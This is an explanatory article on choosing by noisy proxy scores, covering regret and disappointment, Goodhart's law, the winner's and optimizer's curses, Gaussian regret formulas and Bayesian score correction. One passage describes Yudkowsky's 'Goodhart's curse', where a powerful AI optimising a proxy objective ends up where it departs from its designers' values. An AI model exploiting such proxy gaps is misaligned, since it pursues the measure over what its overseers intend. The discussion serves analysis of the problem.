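# Choosing on a Noisy Proxy: Regret Bounds and Goodhart's Law

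## What is lost when a choice is made on a proxy?

People choose on a proxy when they rank options by something they can observe because they cannot yet observe what matters. Universities admit applicants on examination marks, companies fund the project with the highest estimated return, and engineers keep whichever program scores best on a set of tests. The top option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its score is too high. Depending on the kind of error in the scores, the chooser can lose a modest, predictable amount or nearly everything the selection should have gained.

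### Value, proxy and error

Each option has a true value V, which the chooser wants to be high but cannot observe when choosing, and a proxy score U, which the chooser can observe. The error X is defined as U − V, so the equation U = V + X holds for every proxy, however bad. The only substantive assumptions are about X, namely how large it is, whether it depends on V, and how often it takes extreme values.

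Candidates come from a base distribution, which is the population of options before any selection, and ρ is the correlation between U and V in that population. In best-of-n selection, the chooser draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. In top-fraction selection, the chooser keeps the fraction α of candidates that score above a threshold. Selection is stronger when n is larger or α is smaller, and taking the best of 100 is roughly as strong as keeping the top 1%.

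Two different quantities describe how the choice turned out. Regret is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one. Disappointment is the chosen option's score minus its own true value. An invented example with five options keeps them apart:

| Option | True value V | Score U | Error X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 2 |
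| D | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| E | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The chooser takes C, which has the highest score. B is worth 5 and C is worth 4, so the regret is 1. The chooser expected 6 and received 4, so the disappointment is 2.

Adding ten points to every score raises disappointment to 12 but leaves regret at 1, because the ranking has not changed. If three points are instead subtracted from the original scores, C scores 3 but is worth 4, so the chooser is pleasantly surprised and has still lost 1. Comparing forecasts with results therefore reveals only disappointment. Regret usually stays hidden because nobody finds out what B would have delivered.

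Disappointment equals the regret, plus the amount by which the chosen option's score exceeds the best option's, plus the error in the best option's score (own derivation). In the example, 2 = 1 + 1.5 − 0.5.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the best-known remark about proxies, came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by monetary targets, and each country tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had tracked nominal incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. The British economist Charles Goodhart describes this in a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he proposed that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it in order to control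 something. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, traces the law to his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience".

Most people now know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her article *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) was about the spread of audit in British universities, not about the money supply.

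Goodhart himself called his sentence a "humorous, throwaway line"; it rested on limited empirical observation and gives no quantitative result. He had in mind that people under control change their behaviour to meet the target, and that the authorities may look away or change their own conduct to claim success. In the terms above, the error X changes because someone is selecting on U. This is a stronger claim than saying that scores contain errors, and losses can arise even if selection doesn't change the error.

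### Three curses

The oldest of the related results is the winner's curse, which concerns auctions. According to the Experimental Economics Center (2006), Capen, Clapp and Campbell first worked out the mathematics in 1971 for companies bidding on oil leases. Suppose an item is worth the same to every bidder, and each bidder has a noisy estimate of its worth. The highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated most, so the winner pays too much.

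Max Bazerman and William Samuelson produced the winner's curse in a classroom by auctioning jars worth $8 each. Thaler (1988) reports that across 48 auctions, the students' mean estimate was $5.13, but the mean winning bid was $10.01, for an average loss of $2.01. The winner can therefore bid too high even when the bidders' average estimate is too low. The experimenters' paper, *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, finds that the effect is worse when the item's value is more uncertain and when there are more bidders.

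The optimizer's curse can occur without rivals or a price. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a single decision maker who estimates the true value μ of several alternatives and chooses the one with the highest estimate V. Even if every estimate is conditionally unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero for any given set of true values, the decision maker should expect disappointment, because selection favours alternatives with upward errors.

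*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves the theorem with a short chain of inequalities, and the identity from the five-option example gives the same result. Which option is truly best depends only on the true values, so the error on that option averages zero. The score gap cannot be negative, because the chosen option has the highest score, and regret cannot be negative either. Average disappointment is therefore at least zero. The identity also shows that, with unbiased estimates, average regret can never exceed average disappointment, which the theorem does not state (own derivation).

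Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, which Ben-Haim reprints, has three alternatives all worth zero, with independent normal estimates of standard deviation 1. The expected disappointment is 0.85, rising to 1.03 with four alternatives and 1.54 with ten. These figures are the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws, written e_n, which grows slowly with n and never exceeds √(2 ln n). The regret is always zero because the alternatives are equally good.

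Spreading out the true values changes both disappointment and regret. Suppose the three alternatives are worth −Δ, 0 and Δ. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original paper's disappointment figures for this case. At Δ = 1, the decision maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally published. At Δ = 3, the decision maker picks the best alternative 98% of the time and expected disappointment falls to 0.07. Regret is zero at Δ = 0. Every wrong pick loses at least Δ, so average regret must be at least 0.27 at Δ = 1 and about 0.06 at Δ = 3 (own arithmetic). Regret is largest at intermediate values of Δ, where the alternatives differ enough to matter but too little to tell apart reliably.

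Errors that all the options share do less harm. If every plan for developing an oil field relies on the same estimate of the oil in place, a mistake in that estimate moves all the scores together and does not change the ranking. Smith and Winkler therefore expect positive correlation among the options' scores to reduce disappointment.

In *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) analysed 5,610 choices among transport infrastructure projects from 2000 to 2014, with a total cost overrun of $2.77 billion. They attributed only about 24% of the overrun to systematic bias in the estimates, which leaves roughly three quarters to selecting on noisy estimates. Realised values were available only for the selected projects, so this split depends on a fitted statistical model. It also covers only disappointment with the selected projects, not how much better the rejected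 ones would have been.

Despite the optimizer's curse, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet if the estimates are equally noisy and the decision maker had no prior reason to favour any option, though it is less good than it looks. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink the estimates using Bayesian methods. Unequal noise is more dangerous. Suppose five actions are worth $10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $2, and five more are worth −$20 each, with a standard deviation of $100. Even if all ten estimates are unbiased, one of the bad actions ranks first about nine times in ten, at a regret of $30 (own arithmetic).

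That illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, who coined the name "Goodhart's curse" for a combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. He had in mind a powerful AI system that optimises an objective U, which its designers intended to match their own values V. Even if the system evaluated U without error, a search for very high U would land more often than chance on places where U exceeds V. These are the places where the designers got something wrong, and a wider search can reach more of them.

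The three curses involve different claims. In the winner's curse, a buyer loses money because the price reflects an overestimate. In the optimizer's curse, the forecast for the selected option is too high on average, though the option may well be the right one. Yudkowsky claims that the selected option may itself be terrible. His claim is the most consequential of the three and the least precise. He acknowledged that nobody had convincingly written out its exact conditions. He also granted that when U and V are jointly normal and positively correlated, picking the highest U is the best strategy available and will probably find a very high V.

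### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sorted these failures by mechanism. (Their letters are G for the goal and M for the metric.)

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its error, so a basketball team picked purely by height will play less well than its height suggests.
- Extremal Goodhart: selection reaches a region where the familiar relation between proxy and value no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low beyond its design limits.
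- Causal Goodhart: the chooser intervenes to raise the proxy in a way that does nothing for the value, like someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain.
- Adversarial Goodhart: other people with goals of their own exploit the proxy, as in the story of the colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras.

The basketball and umbrella examples come from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which treats regressional Goodhart and the optimizer's curse as the same thing. The two share a mechanism, although strictly speaking the curse is a statement about disappointment.

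The equation U = V + X describes the regressional variant when the error X keeps the same distribution whatever the chooser does. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable, because any inexact metric will diverge from the goal in the tail. It is fairly benign in their simple model with normal noise, where options above a high threshold fall short of their scores but are still better on average than the rest. In the other variants, the proxy's relation to value changes under selection or intervention. They can still be written as U = V + X, but the X measured beforehand is no longer the relevant one. Goodhart's monetary targets are an example, since banks and borrowers could respond to the target.

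Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the variants of Goodhart's law tend to appear in sequence as optimisation grows stronger, with the regressional variant first and the adversarial one last. They offer this as a rough generalisation, without proof. If it is approximately right, a proxy that has passed a test under weak selection has mostly been tested for the regressional variant.

### Why an ordinary correlation is not enough

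A proxy can correlate strongly with true value and still lead to the wrong choice. In the five-option example, ρ is 0.87, yet the chooser picked the wrong option. Among the three highest scorers (A, B and C), the correlation is only 0.24 (own arithmetic). Their true values are closer together than those of the full set, but their errors are no smaller, so the errors affect their ranking more.

The larger problem is that ρ summarises the whole base distribution, and the top of the ranking is a tiny part of it. Consider two proxies for a true value that follows a standard normal distribution. One has independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other equals the true value except for a random flaw that adds ten points to the score of one option in 10,000. Both have a correlation of about 0.995 with the true value.

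If we draw 100,000 candidates and keep the top scorer, the winner under the first proxy has a true value that averages about 4.4, and the regret is around 0.02. Under the second proxy, about ten candidates will be flawed, and one of them will win. Its true value averages about 1.5, for a regret of nearly 3 (own arithmetic, as are all the figures for this example). Testing the second proxy beforehand on 1,000 ordinary options would probably not have helped, because about nine times in ten the sample would have contained no flawed option and the measured correlation would have been exactly 1.

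The flaw in that example was present from the start, in options too rare to show up in a test. The relation between proxy and value can also bend gradually. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a model fitted to ordinary cases, where a straight line works because the curved terms are small. Selection then favors extreme cases, where those terms dominate. More data from ordinary cases would make the estimate of ρ more precise but would not establish what happens at the extremes. The correlation determines the regret only under a further assumption about the extremes, such as joint normality of V and X.

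## How large is the regret when value and error are Gaussian?

If V and X are jointly normal, their correlation ρ determines what fraction of the gain from a perfect measurement is lost. Joint normality means that every weighted sum of the two variables is normal (Gaussian), as happens when both are normal and independent. A chooser who takes the highest-scoring of n independent candidates has an average regret of (1 − ρ)·σ_V·e_n, where σ_V is the standard deviation of the true value. At ρ = 0.8, the chooser loses a fifth of the gain from a perfect measurement, whether there are ten candidates or a million.

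### From score to expected value

Let V and X both average zero for now. The true value splits into a part that follows the score and a remainder R:

V = βU + R, where β = Cov(V, U)/Var(U) = ρ·σ_V/σ_U

This choice of β makes R uncorrelated with the score U. Because R and U are jointly normal, they are also independent, so R averages zero at every score. An option that scores u is therefore worth βu on average, and the graph of expected value against score is a straight line, even at extreme scores. The standard deviation of R, σ_V·√(1 − ρ²), is also the same at every score.

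When the error is independent of the value, the covariance of V and U is simply σ_V², which gives

ρ = σ_V/√(σ_V² + σ_X²) and β = σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²) = ρ²

Take a true value with a standard deviation of 1 and an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.75. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.5625) = 1.25, so ρ = 0.8 and β = 0.64. An option that scores 4 is worth 2.56 on average, give or take 0.6. (All figures for this example, here and below, are own arithmetic.)

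Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, picture the options as an elliptical cloud, with the score on the horizontal axis and the value on the vertical. The line that gives the expected value at each score runs through the leftmost and rightmost points of the ellipse. It is flatter than the long axis, which many people would guess is the right line. In the example, using the long axis would give an option that scores 4 an expected value of about 3.03 instead of 2.56.

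A high score usually reflects both value and error because normal tails thin out so quickly. Of the draws at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach five. A high total from one component alone would take an extremely rare draw, so it is less likely than the same total from two moderately rare draws. In the example, the most likely way to score 4.05 is a value of 2.59 plus an error of 1.46. That combination is about 19 times as probable as a value of 4.05 with no error, and about 11,000 times as probable as an error of 4.05 on an average option. Thomas and Kwa warn against treating this model as the default, because real quantities often have heavier tails.

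### The best of n

The next ingredient is e_n. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a general integral that for the largest of n draws becomes

e_n = n·∫ x·φ(x)·Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The factor n appears because any of the n draws can be the largest, and the other n − 1 must all fall below it. Gwern notes in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* that the integral has no exact general formula, so people evaluate it numerically or approximate it.

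*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) tabulates the expected gap between the largest and smallest draws. By symmetry this gap is twice e_n, so the table implies that e_n is 2.51 for a hundred draws. For larger samples, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) offers the formula (0.2069·ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which gives 3.24 for a thousand draws and 4.87 for a million. An older approximation from *Accurate Approximation to the Extreme Order Statistics of Gaussian Samples* (Chen and Tyler, 1999) gives 3.22 and 4.84. Numerical integration gives 3.24 and 4.86 (own arithmetic).

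The regret now follows in four steps:

1. The scores have standard deviation σ_U, so the highest of n scores averages σ_U·e_n.
2. The chooser looks only at scores, and R is independent of them, so the winner's remainder still averages zero. Its true value therefore averages β·σ_U·e_n = ρ·σ_V·e_n.
3. A chooser who could see V would pick the largest of n true values, which averages σ_V·e_n.
4. The difference is the average regret, (1 − ρ)·σ_V·e_n.

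Disappointment averages (σ_U − ρ·σ_V)·e_n. For independent error this simplifies to σ_X²·e_n/√(σ_V² + σ_X²).

In the running example, the formulas give these averages:

| Candidates n | e_n (also the best true value) | Score of the pick | True value of the pick | Regret | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.92 | 1.23 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.13 | 2.01 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
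| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.05 | 2.59 | 0.65 | 1.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 6.08 | 3.89 | 0.97 | 2.19 |

If the true values have a non-zero average, that average adds equally to the value of the pick and the value of the best option, so the regret does not change. A non-zero average error, like the ten points added to every score earlier, changes the disappointment but not the regret.

A single selection can turn out much better or worse than the averages in the table. Balakrishnan and colleagues also approximate the standard deviation of the largest draw, which is about 0.35 for a thousand candidates. Combined with the spread of R, this gives the pick a standard deviation of 0.66 around its average of 2.59.

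If the error is independent of value, then after subtracting the means, disappointment is (1 + ρ)/ρ times the regret, which is always more than double (own derivation). At ρ = 0.8 the ratio is 2.25. A chooser can therefore use the disappointment to estimate the regret, which it usually can't observe. For example, if a company's selected projects fall short of their estimates by 1.46 on average, and it trusts the Gaussian model with ρ = 0.8 and unbiased estimates, it can infer that better information would have gained it only about 0.65.

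### Why the regret grows while its share stays fixed

A normal distribution has no upper limit, so e_n eventually passes any number as n increases. The regret is a fixed multiple of e_n, so it also grows without limit. It grows slowly, because e_n rises roughly with the square root of ln n. In the example, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the regret only from 0.65 to 0.97.

The attainable gain grows at the same rate as the regret. On average, a random pick is worth zero and the best option is worth σ_V·e_n, so the attainable gain is σ_V·e_n. The chooser gets a fraction ρ of it and loses 1 − ρ at every n. A larger regret is therefore no reason to consider fewer candidates. Going from a thousand candidates to a million adds 0.32 to the regret but also improves the chosen option by 1.30. Whether that improvement justifies evaluating 999,000 more candidates is a separate question.

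The same loss looks much larger when measured in candidates. Choosing among 1,000 options at ρ = 0.8 gives the same expected value as choosing among about 130 with a perfect measurement. For a million options, the equivalent number is about 12,000. A proxy that achieves 80% of the attainable gain can therefore waste most of the search, because the last 20% of the gain requires most of the candidates.

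### The tails come apart

The top-scored option is usually good, but in a large enough pool it is seldom the best. Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, collected everyday examples. The fastest servers in tennis are good players but not the best, and the tallest basketball players are not the best in the league. Lewis argues that imperfect correlation is enough to explain such cases, while granting that hidden drawbacks of excess, such as very tall players losing agility, are probably common.

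His explanation depends on there being far more people just below the extreme than at it. Suppose that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are three above. The ten are one standard deviation ahead in intelligence, but none of them is likely to be exceptionally conscientious. Several of the 500 will probably be two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and they will be richer than a typical member of the ten. The ten are still richer on average than the 500, but the richest person is likely to come from the 500.

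Lewis also notes that the gap between an extreme score and the expected outcome grows in proportion to the score. In his example, a factor four standard deviations above average predicts an outcome only two standard deviations above average. He attributes this to an R-square of 0.5, but the calculation requires a correlation of 0.5, or an R-square of 0.25.

Gwern gives the chance that the higher-scored of two candidates is also the better one as ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, or about 80% at ρ = 0.8. Gwern also simulated larger groups to find the correlation needed for an even chance of picking the best candidate. The required correlation is about 0.80 with 12 candidates, 0.91 with 100 and 0.92 with 193. In the running example, with somewhat more than a dozen candidates, the chooser is more likely than not to miss the best one.

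For any fixed ρ below 1, the chance that the same option has both the highest score and the highest value tends to zero as n grows. With a positive correlation, it falls much more slowly than 1/n, the chance for unrelated variables. The probability that a given option passes the top-1/n threshold on both score and value falls roughly as n^(−2/(1+ρ)). Any of the n options might do so, so the chance of a shared maximum falls roughly as n^(−(1−ρ)/(1+ρ)), apart from a logarithmic factor (own derivation). At ρ = 0.8 the exponent is −1/9, and going from a thousand candidates to a million cuts the chance to about a third. Gwern instead concludes that the chance approaches 1/n, citing a 1960 result by Sibuya that the two maxima become independent in the limit. But Gwern's simulation, at a correlation of about 0.25, shows an 11% chance with 20 candidates, more than twice 1/20.

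As n grows, the pick's average value rises, but more candidates are worth more than that average. At n = 1,000 the average is 2.59, and about five candidates are worth more. At n = 1,000,000 it is 3.89, and about 50 candidates are worth more, which still puts that value in the top hundredth of a percent of the population.

This is why Gwern considers the chance of finding the best option a poor measure of a selection procedure. It counts a near miss as a total failure, and a large enough pool will produce a miss even at a correlation of 0.9999. Height can be useful in basketball even if the tallest player is not the best. Lewis likewise concludes that the top-scored option is still the best bet, even though some other option is probably better, because the chooser does not know which.

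### A vanishing correlation among the top scorers

Many choosers keep a group of options instead of a single winner. Let z be the number of standard deviations above average that a fraction α of scores exceeds. The mean of a standard normal variable above z is φ(z)/α, and this quantity takes the place of e_n:

Average true value of those kept = ρ·σ_V·φ(z)/α

Average regret = (1 − ρ)·σ_V·φ(z)/α

Regret here is the group's shortfall relative to an equally large group chosen on V. For the top 1%, φ(z)/α is 2.67, close to the 2.51 for the best of a hundred.

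El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens to the correlation between proxy and value inside the group as α shrinks. They assume independent error and write ε for σ_X/σ_V, the ratio of noise to signal. Their Theorem 2 states that for normal V and X, the correlation among the top fraction α approaches

1/(ε·√(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π))

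This correlation tends to zero as selection becomes stronger. Their proof uses a long series of approximations to integrals, but a derivation from the regression line is shorter (own derivation). The square root approximates z. Above a high threshold, the remaining scores have a standard deviation of only about σ_U/z, because most of them lie just over the line. Multiplying this by the slope β gives the part of the variation in V that the scores explain, ρ·σ_V/z. The unexplained part is still σ_V·√(1 − ρ²), as it was before selection. The ratio of the explained part to the unexplained part is 1/(ε·z), and when this ratio is small, the correlation nearly equals it.

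The exact correlations for the running example show how slow the decline is:

| Fraction kept | Average true value | Regret | Correlation of score and value among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Top 10% | 1.40 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Top 1% | 2.13 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.69 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Top one in a million | 3.96 | 0.99 | 0.24 |

Theorem 2 describes the limit and overstates the correlation at practical levels of selection. For the top 0.1%, it gives 0.44 instead of the exact 0.33, and for the top one in a million, it gives 0.28 instead of 0.24.

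The second and fourth columns measure different things. The correlation measures how well the scores rank the options that remain. The average true value shows whether raising the threshold was worthwhile, and it rises all the way down the table. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plot of the normal case at ε = 1/256 also shows expected value increasing steadily as α shrinks. In this model, entrance marks could be an excellent way for a selective university to choose students from all applicants, even if they barely predict results among the students it admits.

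A reader commenting on Lewis's essay points out that the correlation drops within any narrow band of scores, not just in the tail. In the running example, the correlation for scores between the 45th and 55th percentiles is only about 0.10, much lower than the 0.48 in the top 10%, where the scores are more spread out.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is that selection is essentially fine as long as α is larger than exp(−1/(2ε²)). For an accurate proxy with ε = 0.1, the limit is about 2 in 10²², so selection is practically unrestricted. For the running example, the limit is 41%. The rule concerns whether a strong correlation remains after selection, and in the normal case it sets no limit on useful selection. Someone who took it as a reason never to keep fewer than the top 41% would give up most of the attainable gain. However, El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that heavier-tailed errors can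 make further selection harmful.

### Error that depends on the true value

So far the example has assumed independent error, but the regression argument needs only joint normality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, let the two components covary. Write a for the variance of V, b for the variance of X and c for their covariance. The covariance of V with U is then a + c, and the variance of U is a + b + 2c, so the slope of the regression line becomes

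β = (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that, among options scoring above a high threshold m, the average V approaches β·m and the correlation between V and the score tends to zero, whatever the value of c. They call it "benign" Goodhart when the proxy stops distinguishing among the top options while the true value keeps rising. Covariance can delay the loss of correlation. As c approaches its largest possible size, the options lie almost on a line, and the correlation at any given threshold can be as close to 1 as one likes.

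The regret is still (1 − ρ)·σ_V·e_n, with ρ = (a + c)/√(a·(a + b + 2c)). The average disappointment is (b + c)·e_n/√(a + b + 2c). It is zero when c = −b and negative when c < −b, so in the second case the chosen option is on average worth more than its score. Even then, the regret is positive unless ρ = 1.

Majka and El-Mhamdi remark that a positive covariance lowers the expected true value and a negative one raises it. This holds in their setting of a fixed score threshold, provided that a is greater than b. It can reverse for a chooser who takes the best of n or a fixed fraction. Keeping the variances of the running example and changing only the covariance gives the following:

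| Covariance c | ρ | Average value of an option scoring 4 | Average value of the best-scored of 1,000 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.71 | 2.91 | 2.31 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 2.56 | 2.59 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 2.40 | 2.87 | 0.38 |

When the covariance c is positive, good options tend to have positive errors, which spreads out the scores and makes a score of 4 less unusual. About one option in 300 exceeds 4 at c = 0.3, compared with one in 44,000 at c = −0.3. The scores also rank the options better, so the top scorer among a fixed number of options has a higher value on average. That average increases with ρ, which rises with c as long as b + c is positive.

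Selection lowers the true value only if a + c is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by requiring the variance of V to exceed that of X. Their condition works because the covariance c is at most √(ab) in size, which is less than a whenever b is less than a. The condition is stricter than necessary. If the error is independent of V and has four times its variance, the condition fails, but the slope is still 0.2, so picking high scores still helps.

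Selection does harm only if the error falls, on average, by more than one unit for each unit increase in true value. Suppose V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.6. Each extra unit of value then reduces the expected error by 1.6 and the expected score by 0.6. The slope of value on score is −1/3, ρ is about −0.45, and the top-scored of a thousand options is worth 1.45 less on average than a random pick. Because a + c has the same sign as ρ, a chooser could, under joint normality, detect the problem in a modest sample of ordinary options and do better by picking the lowest score.

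## Can better estimates or more measurements reduce the regret?

A chooser who knows how noisy the scores are can correct them so that the chosen option's score is right on average, which removes the disappointment. The correction reduces the regret only if it changes which option ranks first, and it doesn't when the scores are equally noisy. More measurements improve the choice, but considering extra candidates sometimes improves it more for the same effort.

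### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler propose that the chooser pick the option with the highest expected true value given all the scores, rather than the highest raw score. To calculate these expected values, the chooser first states a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values before any scores come in, and then a distribution for the scores that any given true value would produce. The chooser then uses Bayes' rule to combine the two with the observed scores.

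Smith and Winkler call the key issue "proper conditioning", in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online summary of their paper. An unbiased score is right on average over repeated measurements of one option, whose true value stays fixed. But the chooser knows only the score, not the true value, and so needs an estimate that is right on average over all the options that could have produced that score.

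Correcting the scores removes the disappointment. The scores determine which option is chosen, and that option's corrected score is, by definition, its expected true value given those scores. The expected gap between its true value and its corrected score is therefore zero for every possible set of scores, and so zero overall. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö state this as a proposition that holds for any distributions, normal or not.

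With the right prior, picking the option with the highest corrected score also gives the lowest expected regret of any rule based on the same scores. The value of the best available option doesn't depend on the choice, so minimising expected regret means maximising the expected true value of the pick, which this rule does (own derivation).

In the Gaussian case with equal, independent noise, the corrected score of an option that scores u is

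m + β(u − m), with β = σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²)

where m is the prior mean of the true values. If every score is too high by a known amount, the chooser subtracts that amount first. Because β is positive and the same for every option, a higher raw score always gives a higher corrected score. The ranking stays the same, the chooser picks the same option, and the regret is still (1 − ρ)·σ_V·e_n. In the running example with a thousand candidates, the correction lowers the winner's average score from 4.05 to its average true value of 2.59, and the regret remains 0.65.

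The same is true of the California highway contracts that Vilkkumaa and Liesiö studied, which the state's transport department usually gave to the lowest bidder. Correcting the bids would have cut the overrun from $2.77 billion to $0.25 billion. But the correction doesn't change the order of the bids within a project, so the same contractors would have won and the state would still have paid $27.65 billion (own inference). The department couldn't have computed these corrections at the time, because they depend on quantities that Vilkkumaa and Liesiö estimated from the finished projects. Using the department engineers' cost estimates in place of the prior means would have left an overrun of $0.63 billion.

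Even when the ranking stays the same, the correction can improve the decision if the chooser can pick nothing. Suppose the winner in the running example costs 3. Its raw score of 4.05 is above that cost, but its corrected score of 2.59 is below it, so the chooser should decline it.

### Scores with unequal noise

The correction changes the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. In the earlier example of five actions worth $10 each, scored with noise of $2, and five worth −$20 each, scored with noise of $100, ranking by raw scores has an expected regret of about $27. (Noise here means the standard deviation of the error.)

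Suppose the chooser's prior for every action is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 20. The weight β is then 400/404, or 0.99, for the good actions, which are scored accurately, and 400/10,400, or 0.04, for the bad ones, whose scores are noisy. Multiplying each score by β lowers the average highest score from about 96 to 3.7 among the bad actions and from 12.3 to 12.2 among the good ones. A bad action has to score above roughly 317 before the correction to be chosen. This happens about once in 300 choices, and the expected regret falls to about $0.10 (own arithmetic).

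Removing a known bias from the scores is not enough, and can even make the choice worse. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give an example with twenty options. The true values of the first ten have a standard deviation of 4, and their scores are 2 too high on average, with noise of 1. The true values of the other ten have a standard deviation of 1, and their scores have almost no bias but noise of 10. Subtracting the bias lowers the true value of the pick by about 0.40 on average, because the bias had made the accurately measured options more likely to be picked. Choosing the option with the highest expected true value given its score would almost always select the highest-scoring of the first ten, which is worth about 6.0 on average (own arithmetic).

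Errors can also be correlated. *Estimation of Downside Risks in Project Portfolio Selection* (Kettunen and Salo, 2017) gives the general formula for normally distributed true values and errors. It replaces β in the formula above with the matrix Σ_V(Σ_V + Σ_X)⁻¹, where Σ_V and Σ_X are the covariance matrices of the true values and the errors. Unlike raw scores, the resulting estimates account for errors that projects share. If two projects rely on the same forecast of market size, a high score for one is a reason to lower the estimate for the other, since the forecast may be too optimistic.

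### When a higher score is worse news

Eric Neyman, a computer scientist, has worked through several cases in which a government tests health interventions in randomised trials. The true effects are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A thousand trials have noise with standard deviation 1, and another thousand have noise with standard deviation 3, so the correction multiplies the results of the precise trials by 0.5 and those of the noisy trials by 0.1.

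The highest raw result will usually come from a noisy trial. It averages about 10, but its intervention is worth only about 1.0. The best result from the precise trials averages only 4.6, but its intervention is worth about 2.3 (own arithmetic). Anyone who ranks by raw results therefore loses more than half of the value they could have gained. Neyman finds that even if the interventions in the noisy trials are better by one standard deviation on average, the best-looking intervention after correction will still usually come from a precise trial.

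In the next case, the reader of the trials knows that half are precise and half are noisy, but not which are which. A high result now has two effects on the estimate. It suggests a better intervention, and it also suggests that the trial was one of the noisy ones. These figures follow from Neyman's formula (own arithmetic):

| Trial result | Chance that the trial was precise | Expected true value |
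|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 2.6 | 37% | 0.64 |
| 4.5 | 4% | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.60 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 1.00 |

Between 2.6 and 4.5, a higher result means a lower expected value for the intervention. If a reader's two best results are 4.5 and 2.6, the intervention that scored 2.6 is the better choice. Above 4.5 the expected value rises again, because the trial is already almost certainly noisy and a higher result barely increases that probability. Among all two thousand trials, the top result is usually near 10 and is still the best choice.

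Neyman's last case removes the upper limit on the noise. Each trial's noise level is drawn from a log-normal distribution with a median of about 2, so a few trials are extremely noisy. An intervention's expected value now peaks at 0.57, better than about 72% of interventions, when its measured result is about 2.8. Beyond that point the expected value falls and never recovers, because higher results are more likely to come from extremely noisy trials.

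These reversals happen only when the reader cannot tell precise trials from noisy ones. If the noise of each trial is known, the expected value again rises in a straight line with the result, with a different slope for each noise level. Information about how each score was produced, such as the sample size, can therefore reduce the regret even if no score changes. The reversals also depend on the true effects being normally distributed. If a few interventions are ten times better than the rest, an extreme result is much more credible.

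### Measuring again or adding candidates

Suppose the chooser can afford 200 measurements and a new candidate costs no more than a second reading of an old one. Averaging k readings with independent errors divides the error variance by k, so the correlation between the average and the true value is

ρ_k = σ_V/√(σ_V² + σ_X²/k)

With σ_V = 1, the Gaussian formulas give these averages (own arithmetic):

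| ρ of one reading | Plan | ρ of the score used | True value of the pick | Regret within the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Two readings on each of 100 | 0.63 | 1.59 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | One reading on each of 200 | 0.50 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 0.95 | Two readings on each of 100 | 0.97 | 2.44 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | One reading on each of 200 | 0.95 | 2.61 | 0.14 |

The true value of the pick is proportional to ρ·e_n. Going from 100 candidates to 200 raises e_n by 9.5%, whatever the quality of the readings. Measuring each of the 100 candidates a second time instead raises ρ by 26% if it starts at 0.5, but by only 2.5% if it starts at 0.95, where little error is left to remove. These two ways of using 200 measurements are equally good when the correlation between a single reading and the true value is about 0.82. With 2,000 measurements, the break-even correlation rises to about 0.88, because doubling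 a larger pool raises e_n by less.

At ρ = 0.95, measuring 100 candidates twice gives lower regret than measuring 200 once, but a worse pick. The regret is lower partly because the best of 100 candidates is a lower benchmark than the best of 200. Against the best of all 200, the regret is 0.30 with two readings and 0.14 with one. To compare plans that use different pools, a chooser should therefore use the true value of the pick or a fixed benchmark.

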